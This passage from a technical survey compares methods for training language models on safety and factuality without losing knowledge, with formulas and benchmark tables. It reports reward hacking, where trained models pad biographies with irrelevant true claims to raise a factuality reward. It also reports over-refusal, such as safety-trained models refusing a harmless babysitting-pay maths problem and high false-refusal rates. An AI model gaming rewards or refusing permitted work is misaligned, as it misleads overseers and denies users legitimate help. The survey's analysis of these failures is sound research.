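RubricArmor would also miss the flaw in the painkiller rubric. It counts an attack as successful only if a bad answer gets full marks, and the overdose answer gets 9/14. The rubric already contains the right check, but other criteria can outweigh it. Grouping addresses that problem, while RubricArmor finds missing or vague criteria.

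### Judges that use tools

Liu and Wang address false claims of compliance with a judge, ReVeR, that can run short Python programs. In one test comparing two answers, the letter "p" had to appear at least 15 times. ReVeR counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge, which only read the answers, chose the wrong one every time.

Models trained with ReVeR's reward claimed compliance in at most two of the 541 IFEval answers. Those trained with GRPO followed every instruction on 76.0% of prompts, up from 72.1% for the original model. The tools may not be the only reason for these results, since ReVeR also scores each answer separately instead of comparing pairs and writes its criteria from the request alone. Rubric-RM, which has no tools, also produced very few false claims.

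ReVeR combines criteria differently too. It divides them into hard rules, which an answer either meets or fails, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. If an answer meets $h$ hard rules and its principle scores average $\bar{p}$, its total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so good style can never make up for a broken hard rule. If the correct dose is the painkiller rubric's only hard rule, an answer with the correct dose always beats one without it. If all five criteria are hard rules, they count equally, and the overdose answer wins by 4 to 2. The method therefore depends on choosing very few hard rules.

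Training a rubric-writing model can also make its criteria more generic. Liu and Wang used RL to make their model's rubrics better at separating good answers from bad ones. On chat prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 48.2% to 37.8%, and more of the criteria described general qualities such as accuracy and organisation. Agreement with rubrics written by experts fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on a 100-point scale. But the rubrics picked the better answer on these prompts almost as often as before (52.7% of the time before training and 52.3% after). Preference accuracy, the main measure for RubricArmor, can therefore stay almost the same while the criteria become more generic.

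Python can verify a word count or a calculation, but ReVeR still judges meaning by reading. To check the painkiller dose, a judge would need either a rubric that states the correct limit or access to the leaflet.

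## Training data and objectives that separate style from facts

Some researchers, rather than improving the judge, have tried to change what the model has to learn, so that it can pick up a way of answering without learning new facts or disturbing old ones. They have mostly tested this on biographies and factual questions, while researchers who work on safety data have mostly measured refusals, mathematics and code. There is fair evidence that training can partly separate style from facts, but very little that the separation makes cautious advice more accurate.

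### Teaching the facts before the task

Suppose a training answer gives 1987 as the birth year of someone the model has never come across. The model can lower its loss by memorising the year, or by getting better at producing plausible years, which leads it to invent birth years for other people. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, tried to remove both temptations with a method called Prereq-Tune. For a task such as writing biographies, it works in four steps:

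1. A larger model breaks each training biography into single statements and paraphrases each one several times.
2. The model learns these statements through a LoRA adapter, the knowledge LoRA.
3. The researchers freeze the knowledge LoRA and train a second adapter, the skill LoRA, to write the biographies.
4. They remove the knowledge LoRA and use the original model with the skill LoRA alone.

The third step minimises

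$$L(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_{\text{know}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{skill}};\; D_{\text{task}})$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $D_{\text{task}}$ is the set of biographies, and only $\Delta\theta_{\text{skill}}$ can change. Since the model already has the facts at this point, the skill LoRA gains little by memorising them.

The skill LoRA could still learn which biography goes with which name, without using the stored facts. To prevent this, the researchers invented people and gave each one several versions of a biography. For example, one knowledge LoRA might learn only the birth year of the fictional Avery Linwood, and another only the birthplace. The request for a biography stays the same, but the right answer depends on which knowledge LoRA is attached. A single skill LoRA trains with each knowledge LoRA in turn, so no memorised answer works every time, and it does best by using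 the facts the model currently has stored. The people are fictional because a model might know a real person's birthplace even without the knowledge LoRA.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on real people, medical subjects and short factual questions. For the first two, accuracy is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Training | Biographies | Medical summaries | Short questions |
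|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on real data | 32.70 | 69.94 | 46.42 |
| SFT on familiar subjects only | 41.16 | 65.92 | 45.31 |
| SFT on Prereq-Tune's data, no knowledge stage | 15.44 | 64.44 | 44.98 |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.30 | 74.35 | 47.91 |

For biographies and medical summaries, Prereq-Tune trained only on invented subjects. When the researchers skipped the knowledge stage, training on the same data more than halved biography accuracy. The gain on short questions is small. Prereq-Tune also made fewer claims per biography (16.0 against 20.8 for ordinary SFT), and shorter biographies tend to be more accurate, but it was still more accurate when the researchers compared models across different numbers of claims.

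Calling an adapter a "skill" adapter doesn't ensure that it learns only a skill, because both adapters add to the same model's weights, and training puts whatever lowers the loss into whichever one is being trained. Liu and colleagues tested the separation with two knowledge LoRAs trained on conflicting facts about a new set of invented people. Mira Telka, for example, was an astrophysicist in one version and an architect in the other. With the first LoRA attached, 94.83% of answers matched its version of the facts, and with the second attached, 95.40% matched the second version. They also questioned the skill LoRA alone about the invented facts in its own training data. It answered 3.99% correctly, compared with 58.01% for a model fine-tuned directly on that data.

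This is strong evidence that the skill LoRA didn't absorb the new facts. It is weaker evidence for using several versions of each fact, because the skill LoRA in the Mira Telka test came from the short-question task, which used only one version. The tests also didn't check whether the skill LoRA had weakened particular facts the model already knew. Its higher accuracy on real people makes widespread damage unlikely, but average accuracy can rise even if some facts are lost.

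Of these experiments, the closest to safety training is a version that teaches the model to say "I don't know". The model still wrongly abstained on 33.64% of the questions it knew the answer to, compared with 35.51% for a simpler method.

Developers could use the method on safety data, but it would suit some of that data better than the rest. A stock refusal contains no facts, so the model would have nothing to learn in the knowledge stage. An answer about an overdose might contain a threshold and the name of a crisis service, and the knowledge LoRA could learn those first. The developer would then have to keep that adapter attached or supply the facts some other way, because removing it would remove the name of the service.

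### Training on the model's own answers

A simpler way to keep unfamiliar facts out of the training data is to have the model write the data itself. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) began with a small experiment in which Llama-2 7B wrote biographies with and without retrieved documents. Its claims were correct 55.4% of the time with documents and 39.1% without them. But the model scored only 35.7% after fine-tuning on the more accurate biographies, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on those it had written without documents.

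Preference training made the difference much larger. The score rose to 41.6% when training favored the more accurate of the model's own biographies, and fell to 23.5% when it favored biographies written with documents. The more accurate training data made the model less accurate, probably because it taught the model to state things it hadn't learned.

The full FLAME method applies this to general instructions. The model sorts 3,200 instructions by whether they call for facts. It then trains on answers sampled from the pretrained model for those that do, and on human answers for the rest. DPO then uses two kinds of ranked pairs, one for following instructions and one for factual accuracy. A fact-checker with access to documents chooses the accuracy pairs from the model's own answers.

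With FLAME, 47.9% of the claims in Llama-2 70B's biographies were correct, compared with 42.3% after standard SFT and DPO. The gain didn't seem to reduce helpfulness, since a judge model preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's in 51.2% of comparisons on general instructions. The experiments didn't cover safety data.

The main objection to self-written data is that it preserves the model's mistakes along with its style. In the small experiment, the pretrained model's biographies averaged 14.4 correct claims and 22.0 wrong ones, so most of the claims it was then trained on were probably false. Training on them left its accuracy roughly unchanged. Self-written data can avoid adding new errors, but correcting old ones takes an outside check, and ranking by a fact-checker helped only modestly. Liu and colleagues found no benefit over ordinary SFT when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on its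 own biographies. It scored 30.32%, which was slightly lower.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt FLAME and four later methods, though not Prereq-Tune. Their 70-billion-parameter version of FLAME scored 54.2% on biographies, higher than the published result, but won only 37.7% of the comparisons on general instructions. They had to replace the unreleased reward models and a retired judge, which may explain some of that difference.

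They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After FLAME training, the model's biographies were no more accurate than before (33.8% against 35.1%), and no method produced a substantial improvement. This test is harder for FLAME than the original one because FLAME changes how a base model becomes an assistant, and this model was already an assistant. Each method also had only one training run, often shorter than in the original paper.

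### Rewards for factual accuracy

Several successors to FLAME put factual accuracy into the reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses RL with

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that a search supports. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. The last gives a bonus if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model.

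The formula has the same weakness as the painkiller rubric. The plain answer makes two correct claims, the limit and the liver warning, so its first term is 2/3, or 0.67. An answer with the overdose and nine true remarks about medicines gets 9/11, or 0.82, and the second term increases its lead. Only the judge's bonus could put the plain answer ahead.

Amatya and colleagues found that this reward rises when a biography includes more true claims that don't address the prompt. They call this reward hacking because 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims. But the rate was between 36% and 46% for every method that produced long answers, so the reward allowed padding but did not clearly increase it.

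Other methods try to correct the reward in different places:

- *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each answer in a DPO pair as factual or not, and uses the labels to correct pairs in which people preferred a fluent but wrong answer.
- *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores answers against a checklist of facts prepared in advance, with separate rewards for quality and format and a penalty for length.
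- *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factual accuracy of the reasoning steps to the reward for a correct final answer.

All of these methods target factual answering rather than refusals. Correcting preference pairs would be the easiest to apply to safety training because it changes only the labels. If a rater preferred the overdose answer for its careful tone, a label based on the leaflet could reverse that preference.

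### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* applies self-written data to safety training. It starts with safety answers written by people or other models. The model to be trained rewrites the reasoning and the answer separately, following a short instruction to put them in its own words. A filter replaces a rewrite with the original text if it exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it. Ordinary SFT on the resulting data then updates all the model's weights.

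The researchers tested s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model that lost half its accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They used three safety datasets, including R1-ACT, whose answers include a step-by-step assessment of the harm in a request. Reasoning accuracy is the average score on four tests (GPQA, MATH-500, school maths and MMLU-Pro), and the safety score is the average rate of safe answers on three sets of harmful prompts.

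| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety. Rewriting the training data recovered much of the lost reasoning accuracy with little loss of safety, but the best reasoning score was still nine points below the starting model's. In the 32-billion-parameter version, DirectRefusal lowered reasoning accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data. The safety scores were 97.0 and 93.9, respectively.

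R1-ACT is better evidence than DirectRefusal that resemblance to the model's own writing is what matters. R1-ACT's answers already contained a proper assessment of the request, and rewriting them still raised accuracy by 21 points. The DirectRefusal result doesn't prove this, because the original reasoning is one fixed sentence, and Zhang and colleagues avoided a similar loss with short reasoning written by GPT-4o.

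The most impressive result used a memory-saving form of LoRA. After training on the rewritten data, the model had a safety score of 98.7 and a reasoning accuracy of 59.2%, slightly higher than before training. But the comparison model, trained the same way on the original data, scored exactly the same as the untrained model on all three safety tests. Its training seems to have had no effect, so the comparison can't show how much the rewriting contributed.

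MMLU-Pro is the broadest test of knowledge here, but its scores can't show how much knowledge the model kept. On STAR-1, rewriting lowered the score from 11.0% to 7.6%, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it reached the test's limit of 5,000 tokens.

The filter also doesn't check facts. The model could change a dose or a telephone number while rewriting a safety answer, and the new version would still pass. A developer could reject any rewrite whose numbers and names differ from a checked original, although this wouldn't catch every change of meaning.

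The paper also shows that a model can learn to refuse from very little data. After training on ten of the original examples from any of the three datasets, the model gave safe answers to 88% to 98% of harmful prompts. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, and the model trained on them answered only 43.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The full dataset also includes examples in which the same kind of assessment leads to the conclusion that a request is fine, and the model trained on it answered 81.2%. Including such examples weakens the link between a fixed pattern and a refusal, as does Kim and Kim's removal of the refusal statement.

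### Rewarding safety while protecting reasoning

SAVeR², by Sun and colleagues, combines a small amount of SFT with RL. First, a stronger model writes answers to 100 harmful prompts. Each answer assesses the request, identifies the harmful intent, refuses and suggests something safe. The model being trained learns this pattern through SFT. It then attempts each prompt in a large pool several times, and the researchers discard the easiest tenth of the prompts and keep mostly those of medium difficulty.

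The last stage is GRPO on a mixture of harmful prompts, harmless prompts that look dangerous, and ordinary reasoning problems. For harmful prompts, GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning assesses the risk, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. The reward is the sum of the four grades.

The rewards that the paper calls verifiable are a judge's opinions, unlike the answer to a maths problem. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human graders 90 to 94% of the time, but the grading criteria are a bigger concern. One published grading prompt, for harmless requests that look dangerous, awards 0.2 points each for recognising the user's good intention, separating the safe and risky parts, offering a safe solution, explaining the risks, and containing nothing harmful. None of these criteria requires the solution to be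 correct. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process needs one command, but an answer that also discusses risks could score higher than the command alone.

To protect reasoning, SAVeR² changes the safety gradient $g_S$ whenever it conflicts with $g_R$, the gradient from the reasoning problems:

$$\tilde g_S = g_S - \frac{\min(0,\; g_S \cdot g_R)}{\|g_R\|^2}\, g_R$$

In the earlier example with two weights, $g_S$ was $(1, -0.5)$ and $g_R$ was $(0.2, 1)$. The formula changes $g_S$ to about $(1.06, -0.21)$, which makes its inner product with $g_R$ zero. The original step raised the knowledge loss by about 0.036, while the new step raises it by only 0.006, due to curvature. However, $g_R$ comes from mathematics, code and general questions in the training batch. The formula doesn't directly protect a fact that those questions don't involve, such as the dose of a particular medicine.

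Sun and colleagues report that the method improves safety without reducing general ability. They measure general ability as an average over two mathematics tests, two coding tests and MMLU, and their results for three DeepSeek reasoning models show why that average should be interpreted carefully.

| Parameters | Safety before | After | General before | After | MMLU before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
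| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 48.6 | 50.4 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 64.6 |

The 14-billion-parameter model's general score rose slightly even though its MMLU score fell by 3.1 points. All five tests count equally, so one extra AIME problem, worth 3.3 points, was enough to offset that fall. If the researchers used the full MMLU, the model got more than 400 fewer questions right. MMLU also fell from 86.6% to 85.3% in the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but rose in the 7-billion-parameter model. The losses are much smaller than those from DirectRefusal, but they appear in the test that depends most on knowledge.

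The gradient formula's contribution is also unclear. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on MATH-500 and 33.7% on LiveCodeBench with the formula, and 90.6% and 32.5% without it, differences of about 12 problems and two problems. The model had scored 39.8% on LiveCodeBench before this fine-tuning, so most of the loss in coding remained even with the formula.

Harmless examples made a clearer difference. Without them, training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average false-refusal rate from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding them brought the rate down to 22.3%, while the safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1. The model scored within half a point of its original scores on GDPval and ProfBench, two tests of professional work. This is the most relevant evidence about specialised advice, though it comes from one model.

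### Scoring the output instead of the decision to refuse

OpenAI's safe-completions training changes what the model is rewarded for. OpenAI's earlier models learned whether to comply with a request or refuse it, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic device when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

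Yuan and colleagues begin with SFT on three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a reason and an alternative. In the RL stage, one reward model scores how well the output follows the safety policy ($s$) and another scores how helpful it is ($h$), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The reward is the safety score $s$ multiplied by the helpfulness score $h$, so an answer that seriously violates the policy gets 0 however helpful it is. A flat refusal might have $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with a good alternative might get 0.6. A safe but irrelevant answer also gets a low reward, provided that the helpfulness model scores it low for irrelevance. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this approach as part of a wider move from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives.

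OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one using safe-completions and the other using refusal training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completions model was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. Human reviewers found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. GPT-5 also did better than o3, but the two differ in much more than their safety training.

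Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1, general safety education 2, and a concrete alternative 3. Replacing refusals with redirections therefore raises the score almost automatically. The average also leaves out unsafe answers, so the two models' scores come from different sets of answers.

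None of these measures checks the answers against a reference. In the painkiller example, the overdose answer neither helps anyone commit a crime nor breaks the kind of policy that $s$ measures, so it could easily get $s = 1$. Its reward would then depend on whether the helpfulness model had learned the four-tablet limit. A developer could multiply the reward by a third score that is 0 when a dose contradicts the leaflet. The overdose answer would then get no reward, despite its disclaimers, but someone would have to supply a reliable source for every question of this kind.

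## Limiting which weights safety training can change

Researchers can also restrict how training changes the weights, without changing the safety data or the reward. They have averaged the weights from before and after training, removed part of each weight update, and frozen most of the model. Several of these methods rely on a small sample of reference data to represent everything the model should keep. It is uncertain how well a general sample protects the model's ability in a specialised field.

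### Averaging the old and new weights

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the loss of ability caused by RL from human feedback (RLHF). They taught OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions, then trained it to give helpful and harmless answers. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. As the reward rose, French-to-English translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first, then declined.

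They tried several remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and using LoRA. Each remedy reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. The best trade-off generally came from averaging the weights from before RLHF ($\theta_0$) and after it ($\theta$):

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

The curvature of the losses suggests one reason this could work. Suppose the knowledge loss has a minimum at $\theta_0$ and rises quadratically along the path to $\theta$. Moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way then causes only $\alpha^2$ of the damage. If the alignment loss falls quadratically to a minimum at $\theta$, the averaged model keeps $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the improvement. Halfway along, it would have 75% of the improvement and 25% of the damage.

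Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation: the two models rely on partly different features, and the averaged model can use both. They expected averaging to help most in the early layers, where tasks have the most in common. When they averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the scores on the other tasks improved.

They therefore divided the model into three blocks and gave each block $k$ its own ratio:

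$$\theta_{\text{avg}}^{[k]} = (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_0^{[k]} + \alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]}$$

They chose the three ratios to make high-reward answers more likely while keeping the mean ratio fixed. This improved the trade-off further, but only slightly on a larger model. For Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. With six or nine blocks, the reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

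The researchers recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they say reduces the losses without lowering the reward. Their formula would then make the averaged model 80% the old model, so it is surprising that the reward did not fall. They may have measured the ratio the other way round in their experiments.

Later results are less favourable. In their large study, Harmon and colleagues found that merging models does not reliably reduce forgetting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested averaging on safety data. They trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini, using SFT and then DPO. The averaged model kept 56% of the improvement in resisting jailbreaks, but also 31% of the loss in instruction following and 61% of the loss on short factual questions. This is a much worse trade-off than the quadratic example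 predicts.

### Removing the conflicting part of each step

OGPSA, a method proposed by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, changes each training step instead of the finished weights. Like SAVeR², it subtracts the part of the safety gradient $g_S$ that lies along the gradient of the abilities to protect. In the earlier example with two weights, this changes $g_S = (1, -0.5)$ to $\tilde g_S = (1.058, -0.212)$. The new gradient is perpendicular to the knowledge gradient $g_K = (0.2, 1)$, so a small step along it leaves the knowledge loss unchanged to first order.

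The step still makes most of the original progress on safety. To first order, the share it keeps is

$$\frac{g_S \cdot \tilde g_S}{\|g_S\|^2} = 1 - \cos^2\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two original gradients. Here the share is $1.163/1.25$, or 93%. No other step of the same length at right angles to $g_K$ lowers the safety loss faster. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, nothing would be left and safety training would stop.

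SAVeR² makes this change only when the gradients conflict. OGPSA always makes it, so it also removes the part of a step that would improve both safety and knowledge. It protects several abilities at once as follows:

1. Calculate the average gradient on a batch from each reference set. The main experiments used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, discarding near-duplicates, and store them as the columns of a matrix $U$.
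3. Replace each safety gradient with $g_S - U(U^\top g_S)$ before updating the weights.
4. Recalculate the reference gradients every 30 steps in SFT and every five in DPO, because they change as the weights change.

With a batch size of 128, this requires calculating the reference gradients about eight times in SFT and 16 times in DPO. After SFT, accuracy on short factual questions was 3.61% when OGPSA refreshed its directions, but only 1.02% when it kept them fixed and 0.79% without OGPSA. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes without OGPSA, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples mixed in instead.

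The table shows Qwen2.5-7B after SFT and DPO. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Training | Jailbreak resistance | SimpleQA | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.83 | 3.33 | 34.18 | 73.50 | 64.33 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.53 | 0.53 | 30.98 | 72.14 | 51.94 |
| Averaged weights | 73.44 | 1.62 | 31.08 | 72.93 | 60.44 |
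| LoRA | 100.00 | 0.00 | 21.04 | 64.79 | 29.39 |
| General data mixed in | 73.16 | 3.49 | 28.45 | 70.86 | 56.93 |
| OGPSA | 97.14 | 3.03 | 31.31 | 70.64 | 63.96 |

OGPSA kept nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions, but its score on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge here, fell by 2.9 points, about twice as much as with no protection. Compared with ordinary training, OGPSA made the model slightly more resistant to jailbreaks but slightly less likely to refuse harmful prompts on two other safety tests, XSTest and WildChat.

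The researchers report that the average relative gain across ten tests rises from 33.98% to 42.74%. Because the gains are relative, a test with a very low starting score has a large influence on the average. SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 points of the 8.8-point rise, although its accuracy rose only from 0.53% to 3.03%. Refusals could explain much of the original fall on SimpleQA, since unanswered questions earn no credit. The researchers used only the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so its score doesn't measure how often the model refused harmless ones.

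An average gradient can also hide damage to individual facts. The knowledge gradient $(0.2, 1)$ could be the average for two questions with gradients $(1.2, 1)$ and $(-0.8, 1)$. After a projected step with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss on the first question falls by about 0.106 and the loss on the second rises by the same amount. The average loss stays the same even though the model does worse on the second question, and using two reference directions can't prevent this for thousands of separate facts.

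### Keeping a layer's outputs fixed

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect what the model computes for each reference token. Their method, NSPO, works on one layer at a time. A linear layer multiplies each input vector by a weight matrix $W$. The researchers run general text through the original model and collect the layer's input vectors as the columns of a matrix $K$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

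$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

so the layer gives the same output for every reference token. Because the layer is linear, this holds for updates of any size, whereas OGPSA's protection holds only for small steps.

$K$ has one column per token, which makes it too large to use directly. The researchers use $KK^\top$ instead, a smaller matrix with the same null space (the set of directions that the reference inputs don't use). They decompose it as

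$$KK^\top = U \Lambda U^\top$$

Each column of $U$ is a direction, and its eigenvalue in $\Lambda$ measures how strongly the reference text uses it. The researchers keep only the columns with eigenvalues below 0.0005 to form a matrix $\hat U$, then multiply each safety gradient by $\hat U \hat U^\top$.

If the only reference input were $(0.2, 1)$, this would turn the gradient $(1, -0.5)$ into $(1.058, -0.212)$, as before. Adding a second input, such as $(1, 0)$, would block every update in this two-dimensional layer. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but 1,000 reference examples contain far more tokens than that, so they may use every direction at least slightly. The threshold allows changes in directions they barely use, so the protection is approximate.

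Niu and colleagues ran GRPO on about 11,000 safety prompts, using a safety classifier to supply the reward. The reference data mixed common-sense, mathematics and coding examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 13.83% to 0.50% on HarmBench and from 41.88% to 19.54% on SORRY-Bench. MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 71.71% to 71.74%, and accuracy on school maths rose from 81.65% to 81.96%.

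When safety training could change only some of its weights, Llama-3-8B lost 0.15 points on MMLU and gained about one point on school maths, though its win rate on general instructions fell from 96.15% to 93.23%. DPO with safety labels lowered the same model's MMLU accuracy by six points and its maths accuracy by almost 13.

The projection seems to be responsible for much of this. Models trained with neither the projection nor the usual KL penalty became safe but lost general ability. Restoring only the KL penalty protected that ability but made the models much less safe.

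One example in the paper shows a failure that these scores could miss. The NSPO model received a prompt for a social media post presenting the attack on Pearl Harbor as barely a surprise. It wrote the post, then added a note calling the post misleading because there had been no clear signs of an imminent attack. The same note referred to "significant intelligence failures" before the attack. The note looks like a careful correction, but a reader could not tell from it whether there had been warning signs.

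### Training only some attention heads

The method in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, called CAST, freezes most of the model's attention heads during safety training. To choose which ones to train, the researchers compare each head's gradients on 500 MMLU questions and 500 harmful prompts. They also switch off each head in turn and rank the heads by how much this changes MMLU accuracy ($R_{\text{gen}}$) and refusals ($R_{\text{safe}}$), with both ranks scaled from 0 to 1. A head's conflict score is

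$$C = \frac{1 - \cos(g_S, g_K)}{2}\; e^{R_{\text{gen}} - R_{\text{safe}}}$$

The cosine between the two gradients in the earlier example is $-0.26$, so the first factor is 0.63. A head with these gradients that ranks 0.9 for MMLU and 0.1 for refusals scores 1.4. With the ranks reversed, it scores 0.28, which makes it a better candidate for safety training.

The researchers sorted the heads by score, divided them into four equal groups and trained one group at a time on 10,000 examples, half of them harmless. They changed only the query matrices, which help determine the tokens a head draws information from. All results are averages of three runs.

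| Model | Heads trained | MMLU | School maths | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 59.38 | 87.40 | 67.22 |
| | All | 46.28 | 20.80 | 90.61 |
| | Random quarter | 52.56 | 75.73 | 94.43 |
| | Highest-conflict quarter | 48.52 | 68.80 | 91.79 |
| | Lowest-conflict quarter | 55.73 | 77.20 | 92.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 68.63 | 91.00 | 57.33 |
| | All | 67.81 | 24.20 | 88.67 |
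| | Random quarter | 67.35 | 71.40 | 78.56 |
| | Highest-conflict quarter | 65.68 | 36.20 | 77.32 |
| | Lowest-conflict quarter | 68.28 | 83.80 | 81.50 |

Training the lowest-conflict quarter of heads preserved the most accuracy in both models, but most of the advantage over training every head came from training fewer heads. In Llama, a random quarter recovered 55 of the 56 points on school maths. Choosing heads by lowest conflict helped more in Qwen, but training all of them made Qwen safer.

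The paper describes two kinds of failure in the models with all heads trained. One problem was to find the total number of frogs in two lakes, where the first had 45 and the second had 20% fewer. The model answered 66 with no working, but the correct total is 81. Another problem was to calculate the pay for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, and the model's reply was an apology that it could not answer. The model with only its lowest-conflict heads trained worked through both problems correctly.

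These examples suggest that the model had learned when to skip its reasoning or refuse, and may not have forgotten any mathematics. The Qwen scores fit this explanation, since training all the heads lowered the school maths score by 67 points but lowered the score on MMLU, where each answer is only a letter, by less than one.

The results don't fit the paper's claim that a small group of high-conflict heads causes most of the damage. When the researchers trained the two middle groups of Qwen's heads separately, school maths accuracy fell to about 30% each time, lower than when they trained the highest-conflict group.

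Gradient projection also prevented much of the damage. Projecting conflicting gradients while training all of Llama's heads, with MMLU questions as the reference, raised its maths score from 20.80% to 71.00% and lowered average safety by less than a point. Combining projection with training only the lowest-conflict heads raised the maths score to 82.20%. In Qwen, projection alone raised the score from 24.20% to 88.20%, but average safety fell by almost 12 points.

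CAST leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged in every comparison. The researchers note that these layers are important for storing facts, so the experiments can't show whether choosing the right attention heads would protect facts when training also changes the rest of the model.

### What LoRA does and does not limit

Every model in the CAST experiments was trained with LoRA, including those that lost 67 points on school maths, so LoRA alone doesn't prevent large losses. LoRA limits the rank of an update but not its direction. For an input $k$, it changes a layer's output by $BAk$, which is zero if $Ak = 0$. NSPO is designed to find updates that make this change zero on its reference data, but ordinary LoRA training is not.

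In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, LoRA did more damage than ordinary training. The LoRA-trained model resisted every jailbreak but answered no SimpleQA questions correctly, and it scored below the 25% chance level on GPQA. It may have been refusing or failing to give usable answers. The researchers used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for LoRA and list $10^{-6}$ for their other training, so the result may depend as much on the settings as on LoRA.

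LoRA can also leave a model insufficiently safe. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* that it usually falls short of full fine-tuning because it starts from random directions, and safety-related directions overlap with unrelated concepts. Their method, SAILS, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal states into more interpretable features, to find the features that differ most between safe and unsafe answers. It then starts the adapter in those directions. On Gemma-2-9B, SAILS reached a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 points higher than full fine-tuning, while training only 0.19% of the weights.

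Their theoretical argument is weaker than this result. They prove that a competing method can't recover all the safety-related directions, but that method calculates only one, so it would fail whenever there are several. LoRA can learn as many directions as its rank allows.

For reasoning models, the results depend heavily on the training data. When the safety data was in s1.1-7B's own words, LoRA made the model safe and preserved its reasoning accuracy, but with the original data LoRA had no effect on safety. An adapter that preserves reasoning may have learned very little, so its accuracy is only informative alongside its safety score.

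### Does the reference data cover what matters?

OGPSA, NSPO and CAST all rely on a small sample to represent the abilities a model should keep. Lin and colleagues found an early counterexample. They used an existing method to choose a separate averaging ratio for each of the model's 26 layers, based on reading comprehension data. The resulting model did poorly on common-sense questions, which that data didn't cover.

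Another method tested was mixing pretraining text into RLHF, using up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. This beat weight averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation, perhaps because even that much text was a tiny part of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining.

More recent tests changed the subject of the reference data:

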